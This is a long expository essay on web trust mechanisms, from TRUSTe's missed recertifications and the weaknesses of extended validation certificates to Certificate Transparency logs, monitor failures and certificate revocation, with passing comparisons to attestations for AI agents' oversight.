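TRUSTe also promised to recertify every member each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement over reviews that TRUSTe had never carried out. The FTC's formal complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, lists more than 1,000 missed reviews between 2006 and January 2013. A review should have caught changes in a member's privacy policy, ownership or business model, such as a decision to start selling advertising.

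Members had to display a clickable seal. It linked to a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the member's name, the seals it held and their validity dates. This was a sound defence against copied seals, but a visitor who clicked could still find a genuine seal on a site that nobody had reviewed that year.

After TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it also kept recertifying members whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, in wording that TRUSTe had supplied. Some policies still said this in the autumn of 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process.

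### Extended validation and the other Stripe

For an extended validation (EV) certificate, a CA checks more than control of the domain. PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) says the CA confirms that the owner is a registered company in good standing, that it is a real business with a working address and telephone number, and that the person ordering the certificate has the authority to do so. The certificate for Bank of America's site, for example, included the bank's Delaware registration number. For about a decade, browsers showed the verified company name beside the web address, often in green.

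Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), an EV certificate concerns the identity of its subject and "not … the behavior of the Subject", and it gives no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to deal with.

Even the verified company name could mislead. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it from Comodo. The well-known payments company of that name is registered in Delaware. Carroll spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour on the work, and had the certificate about 48 hours after registration, according to his account quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018). Apple's Safari browser showed the company name in place of the address, so an attacker would not even need a convincing domain name, as Carroll noted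 in a passage that Willison reproduces in *Extended Validation is Broken*.

Although the information it had certified was true, Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, then decided that this was a mistake. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) explains that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, apologises and offers a replacement. Meanwhile, another CA had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. Hardeman (2018), writing on Mozilla's security policy forum, called this "technically not a mis-issuance" and saw that as a serious problem for the case for EV. DigiCert (2018) compared new applications with EV certificates it had already issued, but admitted that its process for settling conflicts over names was poorly defined.

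### Did anyone look at the company name?

A false or confusing name matters only if people use the name to decide whom to trust. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested whether users of Google's Chrome did. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a randomly chosen 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of users in each group. A genuine site without its usual company name looks the same as a perfect copy run by an attacker who could not get the certificate. If the name protected people, those who could not see it should have been more cautious.

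| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to a page that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, relative to pages loaded | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Browser's offers to fill in card details that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page loads on which users opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Of these differences, only the one in the last row was statistically significant. The experiment had enough users to detect quite a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in form submissions ran from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37. Users did click the company name, which opened the panel, but they seldom did anything once it was open. Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether the users clicked out of curiosity or by accident. They also examined 20 popular sites individually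 and found one where hiding the name was clearly associated with fewer visits, about 14 per user instead of 19.

All six researchers worked for Google, which had its own plans for Chrome's address bar. The experiment could not detect whether cautious users had typed a throwaway password. It also did not test sites that looked suspicious in other ways, where a missing name might have been enough to put users off.

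A survey by the same researchers bore more directly on Carroll's trick. They showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons a login page from the bank HSBC. The country code beside the company name was correct, missing, or wrong (Mexico, Russia or Brazil). The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group shown a wrong code remarked on it. The survey was artificial, but people asked whether they feel safe probably look harder than usual.

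By then Safari had stopped showing the company name. Google and Mozilla announced in August 2019 that they would move it to a panel that users had to open. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gave the release dates as 10 September for Chrome and 22 October for Firefox. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, conceded that no single study proved the display useless but judged that the research as a whole did not justify showing the name so prominently. Hofmann (2019), writing for Mozilla in *Intent to Ship*, added that nobody had found a fix in the 18 months since the demonstration with colliding company names.

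### The CAs' defence

CAs, which charged more for EV certificates, objected strongly. The trade group that later became the PKI Consortium argued that some users did notice the company name and that browser makers should improve the display and teach people to use it. It also pointed out that without the name, users would have to rely on the web address, which they read badly. Thompson and colleagues' own work supports the point about addresses. When they showed 1,180 people a Google login page at a tinyurl.com address, 85% identified the site as Google.

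The stronger part of the defence is that EV certificates hinder phishers whatever users do. A phisher who wants one has to register a company, pass the checks and wait. Once the fraud is discovered, the CA can revoke the certificate and put the company on a list of names to refuse. *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* (Callan, 2019) concluded that high-volume phishing with EV certificates could not last. At Carroll's prices that seems right for mass phishing, where sites go up and come down within days, but $177 would not deter someone with one lucrative target. The certificate also gives the police a registered company to pursue, although that trail is only as reliable as the company register. A verified name for an AI agent's operator would leave the same kind of trail.

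The phishing figures also partly favour the CAs. According to the PKI Consortium, a study at RWTH Aachen University found EV certificates on 0.4% of phishing sites that had certificates and on 7% of harmless ones. EV therefore passes Edelman's test, which TRUSTe's seal failed. If 2% of all sites were phishing sites, as in the invented example, the probability that a site was a phishing site would be about 0.1% with an EV certificate and about 2.1% without one. An EV certificate is thus strong evidence that a site is harmless, but lacking one is hardly evidence of phishing, because 93% of harmless sites lack one too. To spot a fake, users would have had to notice that a name was missing, which was normal on most sites. This may be why *Certified Phishing* (Drury and Meyer, 2019), the Aachen study, concluded that certificates alone generally cannot separate phishing sites from harmless ones.

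The 0.4% might also have risen if users had started to insist on a company name. Phishers had little reason to pay for EV while they could fool people just as well with a free certificate and a lock symbol.

### Checked claims and misread claims

Stricter checking could have fixed TRUSTe's seal, but it would have done little for EV certificates, because the CA's statement was usually true and users either ignored it or trusted something else. In Thompson and colleagues' country-code survey, between 16% and 35% of each group mentioned the lock symbol or "https" when asked why they felt comfortable logging in, though a phishing site can have those too. No more than 2% mentioned the EV certificate, which makes a stronger claim.

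An issuer of oversight attestations could allow either mistake, by not checking the supervision or by certifying something true that others misunderstand. Software might avoid the users' first error, since a program can read every attestation an agent presents. But a person still has to decide what an attestation allows an agent to do. An administrator at the storage company might take "a person approves every external email" to mean that the agent is safe, and let it delete files even though nobody approves deletions.

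## 2012 to 2026: public logs of certificates

Google would have known at once that it had never ordered DigiNotar's false certificate, but it had no way to see that the certificate existed. By 2012 Google engineers were working on a remedy, Certificate Transparency (CT), in which CAs enter their certificates in logs that anyone can read. According to the timeline on the project's website, transparency.dev, Google opened the first log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates its web crawler had found. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the specification, came out that June, and DigiCert started the first log outside Google in September.

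The logs do not stop a CA from signing a false certificate. They make it hard to hide one from the domain's owner, who knows which certificates are genuine. (Someone reading a log of oversight attestations would usually have no such knowledge.)

### From the CA to the log to the browser

A certificate now usually passes through the following steps.

1. The CA signs a precertificate, which has the same content as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs. Under the specification, signing a false precertificate is as serious as signing a false certificate.
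2. Each log checks that the precertificate chains to a root the log recognises. This keeps out spam and ties every entry to a CA. The log does not check whether the applicant controls the domain.
3. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. In 2018 the period was 24 hours for every log that Chrome trusted.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
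5. The browser rejects the certificate unless it carries timestamps from enough recognised logs. Encryption Consulting, a security firm, gives Chrome's current minimum as two for certificates valid for less than 180 days and three for longer ones.
6. The log adds the entry and signs a new fingerprint of its entire contents.
7. Monitors, which are programs that download new entries, search them for the domain names their users care about.

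CT depends on the fifth step because, as *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) points out, a CA could leave false certificates out of the logs if browsers accepted unlogged ones. But the browser sees only a log's promise to add the certificate, so programs called auditors have to check later that it was added.

### A tree of eight certificates

A large log holds billions of entries, so it is impractical for an auditor to check it by downloading all of it again every day. Laurie and colleagues avoided the need for this with a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole log into one short number. The tree uses a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any piece of data into a 32-byte number called a hash. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.

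For example, a log with eight certificates hashes each one, giving h1 to h8. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. In the table, H(x, y) means the hash of x and y joined together.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Certificates | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | A = H(h1, h2), B = H(h3, h4), C = H(h5, h6), D = H(h7, h8) |
| Halves | P = H(A, B), Q = H(C, D) |
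| Root | R = H(P, Q) |

The log signs the root R together with the number of entries. This signed statement is the tree head.

An auditor who has the fourth certificate and the tree head can check whether the log contains that certificate. The log sends an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, h3, A and Q. The auditor hashes the certificate to get h4, combines h3 with h4 to get B, combines A with B to get P, and combines P with Q. If the result equals R, the certificate is in the log, because nobody could have found other hashes that lead to the same root.

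The proof is 96 bytes, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other seven certificates. Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion), that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor kept the tree head from when the log had six certificates. The root then was H(P, C), because D did not exist yet. The log now sends P, C and D. The auditor checks that H(P, C) gives the old root and that H(P, H(C, D)) gives the new one. Both calculations use the same P and C, so the first six certificates must be the same in both versions. If the log's operator had replaced the second certificate, P would have changed, and no single value of P would fit both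 roots.

Neither proof shows that any certificate is true. A log can keep a perfect record of false certificates.

### How browsers made logging compulsory

Google required logging for extended validation certificates from 2015 and for all other website certificates from April 2018, according to a support page from DigiCert. *SoK* (2023), a survey of logging systems, reports that the share of Chrome's secure connections with at least two valid timestamps passed 60% during 2018. Apple added its own requirement later in 2018, and Firefox followed in 2025.

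In 2015, Google found in the logs a precertificate for google.com that Symantec had signed as a test, an early success for CT. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) credits CT with the removal of several untrustworthy CAs and says that misissued certificates usually went unnoticed before it. Ayer runs a monitoring service, Cert Spotter, and so has a stake in CT, but the rise in reported incidents after the logs opened supports the claim.

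The duty to log certificates came from browser makers. Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, notes that the CA/Browser Forum's rulebook still does not include it. For years a CA could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking the Forum's rules, although the main browsers would reject it. When Ayer (2025), in *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, listed certificates with faulty timestamps, another participant in the discussion, Jeremy Rowley, doubted that any browser maker required CAs to log. Chrome's root policy has required it since 15 June 2026, but Ristic notes that the requirement covers precertificates and that logging final certificates is only recommended.

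As the eMudhra case showed, much software other than browsers doesn't require certificates to be logged. Ristic mentions programming libraries, server-to-server connections and email transfer. An AI agent that calls a service through one of these libraries would accept an unlogged certificate, so the service's owner could not rely on the logs to reveal an impostor.

Logging also reduces privacy, because the names of internal tools and unreleased products become searchable as soon as a CA logs certificates for them.

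### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logs expose an unauthorized certificate only if somebody checks them. Ristic, whose employer sells monitoring, gives the example of jabber.ru, a messaging service. Somebody, allegedly German law enforcement, obtained a certificate for the service and used it to intercept messages. The certificate was in the logs, but nobody was checking them. Ristic argues that logs still deter attackers, because an attacker cannot know whether the victim is checking and leaves a permanent record either way.

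The internet company Cloudflare had far more reason to watch. It runs CT logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It also operates a free service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Someone who impersonated that service could send users to the wrong sites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian CA, Fina, signed twelve certificates for the address without permission.

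| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth |
| 1 September 2025, 05:23 | Someone raises the matter on Hacker News, a discussion site |
| 2 September, 04:50 | A report reaches Cloudflare, whose staff misjudge it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Staff misjudge a second report |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a message on the public CT mailing list |
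| 3 September, 12:16 | Cloudflare alerts Fina, Microsoft and an EU trust service provider |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina revokes the last of them |

The first certificate had been public for more than 18 months before anyone reported the problem. Fina had revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes of issuing them, but the other seven stayed valid for nine days to more than three months.

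Fina said it had been testing its live system and had entered the wrong addresses. The certificates look like tests, since they name a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and domains such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered. But Fina had signed them with the key it used for real certificates, without checking who controlled the address. Its explanation also seemed to treat the certificates' appearance in public logs as part of the error. Cloudflare replied that it was right to publish the certificates and that the mistake was signing them.

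Cloudflare admitted to three failures. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address instead of a domain. Its filters were too weak to pick out suspicious certificates from the large number issued for its names, and staff could not review them all by hand. Because the alerts were noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains. Microsoft had a responsibility too, since it had put Fina on its list of trusted CAs. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla had not, so their users were safe by default.

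To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify either claim. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1 to another network, but it could not have detected someone intercepting traffic on the path between a user and Cloudflare.

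Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Most software that looks up addresses does not require timestamps, so it would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them. But within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates, and it later identified all twelve. Investigators at DigiNotar never managed to compile a complete list.

### What monitors miss

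Few domain owners read the logs themselves. By 2022 the logs were receiving about 15 million new records a day, so most owners who watch at all use an outside monitor. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested six of these monitors in *Certificate Transparency Revisited*. For 52 days in early 2020 they asked each one for the certificates of about 4,000 randomly chosen domains. They pooled the answers, discarded certificates that only one or two monitors had returned (with exceptions for very recent or short-lived ones), and compared each monitor's answers with the pool of 964,050 certificates.

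| Monitor | Certificates missed at least once | Certificates missed every time |
|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | None |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate Spotter | 32.2% | None |
| Entrust Search | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The first column overstates the monitors' failures because it counts a certificate that turned up a day late the same as one that never appeared. SSLMate Spotter also returned an error for most of the certificates it missed, so a user would have known to try again. The second column is more worrying. Entrust capped each search at 5,000 results without telling users, and Facebook's monitor lost certificates when it split long results into pages. Delays were long too. Censys took up to 15 days to show nearly all of its late certificates, and some certificates took 51 days to appear in Entrust's results.

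An attacker could exploit some of these faults. Entrust's search treated capital and lowercase letters as different, but browsers do not. A false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would therefore have worked in a browser, but a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found it.

These results are old. Facebook changed its paging after Sun and colleagues reported the fault, and Entrust closed its search service in January 2025. *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five monitors and found that all of them ignored capitalization, but that unusual characters in a certificate could still make the results incomplete. An attacker would have to control a CA or break into one to exploit this.

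Monitors missed certificates before the 2020 trial and have probably continued to do so since. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) had tested five monitors with about three million certificates. Sun and colleagues report that in those tests, too, no monitor gave complete results for every domain, and between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing. CT has auditors for its logs, but nobody is responsible for checking the monitors, and a domain owner who receives no alert cannot tell whether the monitor missed something or there was nothing to report. Sun and colleagues propose "watchers" that compare several monitors, as their own trial did. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses a version of CT with receipts, which would let a domain owner who finds a false certificate in use test whether the monitor they hired was also at fault.

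### How logs fail

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases a log never added certificates it had promised to add, and in five more it added them after the deadline. Most of the rest were outages lasting several days or tree heads that contradicted each other. Only one failure, the theft of a log's private key in 2020, resulted from a security breach. Most of the others came from faulty design or operation.

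The broken promises matter most for security, because a browser accepts the promise without waiting for the entry. If the logs never added a false certificate, browsers would still accept it, but monitors could not find it. Browsers reduce this risk by requiring promises from more than one log. Newer logs also add the entry before signing the promise, as Ayer recommends. Let's Encrypt shut down its older logs in February 2026 and now runs newer ones.

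The logs are so strict that one small error can put a log out of use. On 30 June 2021 Cert Spotter calculated a root from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and it did not match the root that the log had signed. A single bit in one entry's hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator could not repair the log, because changing the entry to fit the wrong hash was computationally impossible and signing a second root for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like tampering. Yeti 2022 stopped accepting certificates, and browser makers prepared to stop relying on it. Websites kept working because their certificates also carried timestamps from other logs.

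A dishonest log operator could also show different people different trees, which is harder to catch. Suppose the eighth certificate in the example is false. The operator could keep two trees, one with the false certificate and one with a harmless certificate in its place, and sign both roots. The operator would then give victims proofs from the first tree and show the domain owner's monitor only the second. Each tree would be internally consistent, and every proof would pass verification. As *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) explains, the proofs have limited value if everyone sees a different but valid version of the log.

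Observers can guard against a split by comparing tree heads. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the log has misbehaved, and anyone can check that proof. Ayer's count includes four logs with contradictory tree heads, but the causes were mundane: a reused key, a botched recovery and, for two logs, a test system connected to live data. An attacker would also need promises from at least two logs, so a deliberate split is harder to arrange. Still, the proofs alone cannot rule one out, and comparing tree heads works only if observers get them from separate places.

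### Certificates that cannot exist outside a log

Since 2026, browser makers and CAs have been preparing to combine logging with issuance, mainly because of quantum computers. If these become powerful enough, they could work out private keys from the public keys that websites use today. Post-quantum signatures, which resist such computers, are much larger than current ones, and a secure connection needs several. PostQuantum's *Google's Merkle Tree (MTC) Gambit to Quantum-Proof HTTPS* (2026) puts the total at about 14,700 bytes per connection.

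Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a program in February to solve this problem in Chrome. Google chose Merkle Tree Certificates, which use the same kind of tree as CT. The CA puts a large batch of certificates into a tree and signs the tree head once. A browser that already has the tree head needs only an inclusion proof from the website. In the example with eight certificates, the fourth site would send h3, A and Q. PostQuantum gives the smallest proof size as 736 bytes, which fits 23 hashes, enough for a batch of about 8.4 million certificates.

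Let's Encrypt says that in the new design "a certificate cannot exist outside the Merkle tree". Software would have to check the proof that a certificate is in the tree before accepting it, so it would reject any certificate that a CA left out. By contrast, Fina could have left a certificate out of the logs, and software that ignores timestamps would still have accepted it. Domain owners would still have to look for false entries, and outsiders would still have to compare tree heads in case a CA kept two trees.

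TechSpot reported that by early 2026 Chrome and Cloudflare were testing about 1,000 of these certificates on live traffic, each with an ordinary certificate as a fallback. Let's Encrypt planned a trial system for late 2026 and a production system for 2027, when Google intends to open a separate list of CAs for the new certificates. The change became more urgent on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses were not in the US government's post-quantum standards.

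Ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures may come into use alongside the new kind, and Ristic notes that it is not yet clear whether CAs would have to log the ordinary ones.

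## 2014 to 2026: withdrawing certificates and shortening their lives

A log can expose a false certificate, but browsers go on accepting it until it expires or the CA revokes it. A correct certificate can also become dangerous later, if a thief copies the site's private key or the domain changes hands. Revocation is supposed to deal with all these cases, but for most of the web's history it has worked badly, partly for technical reasons and partly because nobody wanted to break working websites.

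### The list and the live query

The older method is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. Each certificate contains the address of its list, and a browser has to download the whole list to check one certificate. Liu, Tome and colleagues examined 2,800 of these lists in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). Entries averaged 38 bytes. The list for the median certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 megabytes. Most lists expired within a day, so browsers could not avoid much downloading by keeping copies.

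The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the list with a live query. The browser sends the CA one serial number and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange usually uses less than a kilobyte of data and often takes less than a quarter of a second. But the browser must wait for the answer, and a page that loads content from many domains can require dozens of them.

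A website can spare its visitors the wait by fetching the CA's signed answer about its certificate and sending both together, which engineers call stapling. In March 2015, only about 3% of certificates were used solely by servers that did this.

### When no answer comes

The internet standard for certificates gives a certificate the status "undetermined" if the browser cannot find out whether it has been withdrawn, but does not specify what the browser should do next. Most browsers accepted the certificate, a policy known as soft failure.

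Suppose a thief has stolen a bank's private key and the bank has revoked the certificate. To use the key, the thief has to intercept a customer's traffic, for example on a café's wireless network. The thief can then usually also block the browser's query to the CA. With soft failure, a browser that gets no answer accepts the revoked certificate. Helme (2020) called revocation "totally broken" as a defence against such an attacker, although people who are not under attack still see the error message.

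The alternative, hard failure, is to refuse the connection. Browser makers thought this was worse because a breakdown at one CA would cut users off from every site that relied on it. Users would then blame the browser, since a less careful one would have loaded the page. The CA's servers would also become attractive targets, because knocking them out could take down thousands of websites. Liu and colleagues preferred hard failure. They argued that CAs could spread their answers across many servers, as other companies do with web pages, and that angry customers would push unreliable CAs to improve. But heise's *Schedule published* describes the CAs' status servers as notoriously overloaded and unstable, so the browser makers' fear seems to have been realistic.

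Site owners could choose hard failure with Must-Staple, a marker in the certificate that told browsers to insist on a stapled answer, but few did. Helme explains in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that owners did not want their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control. A service that checks whether an AI agent's credential is still valid will also have to choose whether to insist on an answer.

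Each live query also showed the CA which site someone was visiting and from which network address. Investigators used these queries to estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims, but the same records can reveal the browsing habits of people who were never attacked. Let's Encrypt did not keep the data but warned that a CA could be legally compelled to collect it.

### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, software that many web servers use for encryption, disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a one-character test message but claim it was about 64 kilobytes long. The server replied with the character and whatever came after it in memory, which might include the site's private key. Mutton (2014) noted in *Certificate revocation* that most servers' access logs were unlikely to show any sign of the theft.

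Since owners could not tell whether they had lost a key, each needed to update the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate. Mutton counted more than 80,000 revocations in the following week. But Liu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that after a month only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so.

Their own study used 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015, which found about 5.1 million valid website certificates. The share of unexpired certificates on a revocation list rose from a little over 1% before Heartbleed to over 8% by the end of the study. Most of these were no longer in use, but more than 0.6% of the certificates that servers were still presenting had been revoked, including one for an Apple login service and one for a US government site. Their owners had asked for the revocation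 but failed to install the replacement everywhere. Another 4,384 certificates contained no address for either a revocation list or a live query, so no browser could have learned that they were revoked.

Liu and colleagues also ran 244 tests on each of 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table covers only the site's own certificate, not those of the CAs above it.

| Browser, 2015 | Did it check the site's certificate? | What if no answer came? |
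|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | Only extended validation certificates | Accepted it |
| Firefox 40 | By live query only | Accepted it |
| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Usually accepted it |
| Opera 31 | Yes | Usually accepted it |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused it |
| All mobile browsers tested | No | Accepted it |

No browser passed every test. The Android browsers requested stapled answers but ignored them, even when the answer was that the certificate had been revoked. Liu and colleagues describe a deadlock in which site owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked.

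### Lists that fit in a browser

Google had already tried to avoid the live query by sending Chrome, from 2013, a list of revoked certificates that the browser could check without contacting anyone. The list was limited to 250 kilobytes. Only about one in 280 of the 11.5 million revoked certificates that Liu and colleagues found ever appeared on it. Even for the thousand most popular domains, it included only 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

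They suggested fitting more revoked certificates into the list with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. To add a revoked certificate, Google's software would compute several hashes of its serial number. Each hash picks out one bit, which the software sets to one. The browser computes the same hashes for the certificate it wants to check. If any of those bits is still zero, the certificate is not on the list. If all are one, it probably is, but other certificates may have set those bits, so the browser downloads the CA's own list to make sure.

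The saving is large. To hold n certificates with a false-alarm rate p, a well-designed filter needs about

n × ln(1/p) / (ln 2)² bits

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a compressed list needs 9.6 bits per certificate, compared with 304 bits (38 bytes) in an ordinary list. Google's 250 kilobytes would have held about 209,000 certificates, many times what Chrome's list contained. All 11.5 million certificates would have needed about 14 megabytes. Mozilla has since built compressed lists, called CRLite, into Firefox.

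### Two mass withdrawals

Better lists help only if the CA is willing to put certificates on them. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require a CA to revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. DigiCert (2025) points out that the deadlines are the same for one certificate as for a mass revocation. Two large CAs have found these deadlines very hard to meet.

| | Let's Encrypt, 2020 | DigiCert, 2024 |
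|---|---|---|
| Fault | Software skipped some checks on which CAs a domain's owner permits | Domain-validation records lacked an underscore |
| Certificates affected | 3,048,289 | 83,267 |
| Deadline (UTC) | 5 March, 03:00 | 30 July, 22:36 |
| Revoked by the deadline | 1,711,396 (56%) | None |
| All revoked or expired | 29 May | 3 August |

The affected certificates made up 2.6% of Let's Encrypt's roughly 116 million, according to SecurityWeek (2020). Some covered several domains, and the software had rechecked the owner's permission for only one. Josh Aas, posting as jaas in *Let's Encrypt*, an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, argued that significant misissuance was unlikely and asked for an exemption from the revocation deadline. Mozilla replied that it does not grant exemptions. A CA has to decide for itself whether the harm from revoking on time outweighs the risk to users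 from delaying, and then answer for its decision.

Let's Encrypt gave priority to revoking 445 certificates whose domain owners' records forbade it to issue them. It also revoked those it believed the owners had replaced, but left the remaining 1,336,893 in place, most of which were still in use. It argued that people who ran into the errors caused by revocation would look for a way round them. The top Google result for Firefox's error message explained how to switch the check off, and Let's Encrypt expected that few people would switch it on again. The certificates lasted only 90 days, so they had all expired by the end of May.

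This decision was probably right for the affected users, but it sets an awkward precedent. Let's Encrypt acknowledged that the same reasoning would apply whenever a CA had to revoke millions of certificates at once, so a CA could miss the deadline because its mistake was so large.

DigiCert's fault was also small. It had left out the required underscore before the random value in some of the DNS records it used for domain validation. The company's incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), shows that about 20 hours passed between the first public notice and the warning to customers. Heise's *DigiCert* puts the number of those customers at 6,807. Some mistook the warning email for phishing, and most had no automated way to replace a certificate.

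One of them, the healthcare company Alegeus Technologies, went to court in Utah and, about three and a half hours before the deadline, won a temporary restraining order that stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. Within an hour, DigiCert gave itself up to four more days to revoke the other customers' certificates. It had meant to separate the urgent cases from the rest, but so many customers claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff could not keep up. Google's Chrome team said it had no authority to grant exceptions, but that this delay alone would not be a reason to penalise DigiCert.

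The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from a Tokyo meeting, sets out the arguments for and against the order. Alegeus said that revocation would block access to healthcare accounts, that DigiCert had broken its contract by supplying badly validated certificates, and that a seven-day delay would do little harm. But the Forum's rules require every subscriber to accept immediate revocation, and the court had not received all the contract documents. The two companies settled within days, so the court never decided who was right. The order still alarmed other CAs, because any customer facing revocation might try the same. The slides suggest requiring CAs to contest such orders, publishing the names of customers who seek them, and asking courts for sanctions.

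DigiCert was also under pressure to revoke certificates on time. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) notes that Google had announced Entrust's removal a month earlier, partly because Entrust had revoked certificates late. An issuer of oversight attestations would probably face the same conflict. If agents cannot do business without an attestation, revoking one could immediately shut down an operator's business, giving the operator a strong reason to sue.

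### Expiry instead of revocation

Every browser checks a certificate's expiry date without help from the CA. In April 2025 the Forum voted to rely much more heavily on this check. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstentions, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all in favour. The ballot calls relying on revocation alone untenable, and argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less likely to be accurate over time.

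Live queries were already being phased out. The Forum had made them optional for CAs in August 2023, and Let's Encrypt switched off its query service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, the older of the two methods.

The benefit of shorter lives is easy to calculate. Suppose that browsers never check for revocation and that a thief is equally likely to steal the key at any moment in the certificate's life of L days. A theft on day t leaves the thief L − t days to use the key, so the average is L/2 days. The table applies this to the schedule in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* and to the six-day certificates that Let's Encrypt now offers.

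| Maximum life | Applies to certificates issued from | Mean exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 1 September 2020 | 199 days |
| 200 days | 15 March 2026 | 100 days |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 | 50 days |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 | 23.5 days |
| 6 days | Already available, by choice | 3 days |

Revocation would have to work very well to reduce exposure as much. Suppose every owner noticed a theft at once and a fraction c of browsers refused the certificate within a day, while the rest never checked. The mean exposure for a 398-day certificate would be c × 1 + (1 − c) × 199 days. Reducing that to 23.5 days would require c to be about 89%. After Heartbleed, most owners had not asked for revocation.

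The mean exposure is half the certificate's lifetime only if the theft happens at a random moment. If a certificate was false from the start, like those from DigiNotar, the exposure lasts its whole lifetime. Sites also replace certificates before they expire. If a site does so after two-thirds of the lifetime and the theft happens while the certificate is in use, the mean exposure rises to two-thirds of the lifetime, or about 31 days for a 47-day certificate. A shorter lifetime doesn't help a site that keeps the same key when it renews, because the thief can use the new certificate too.

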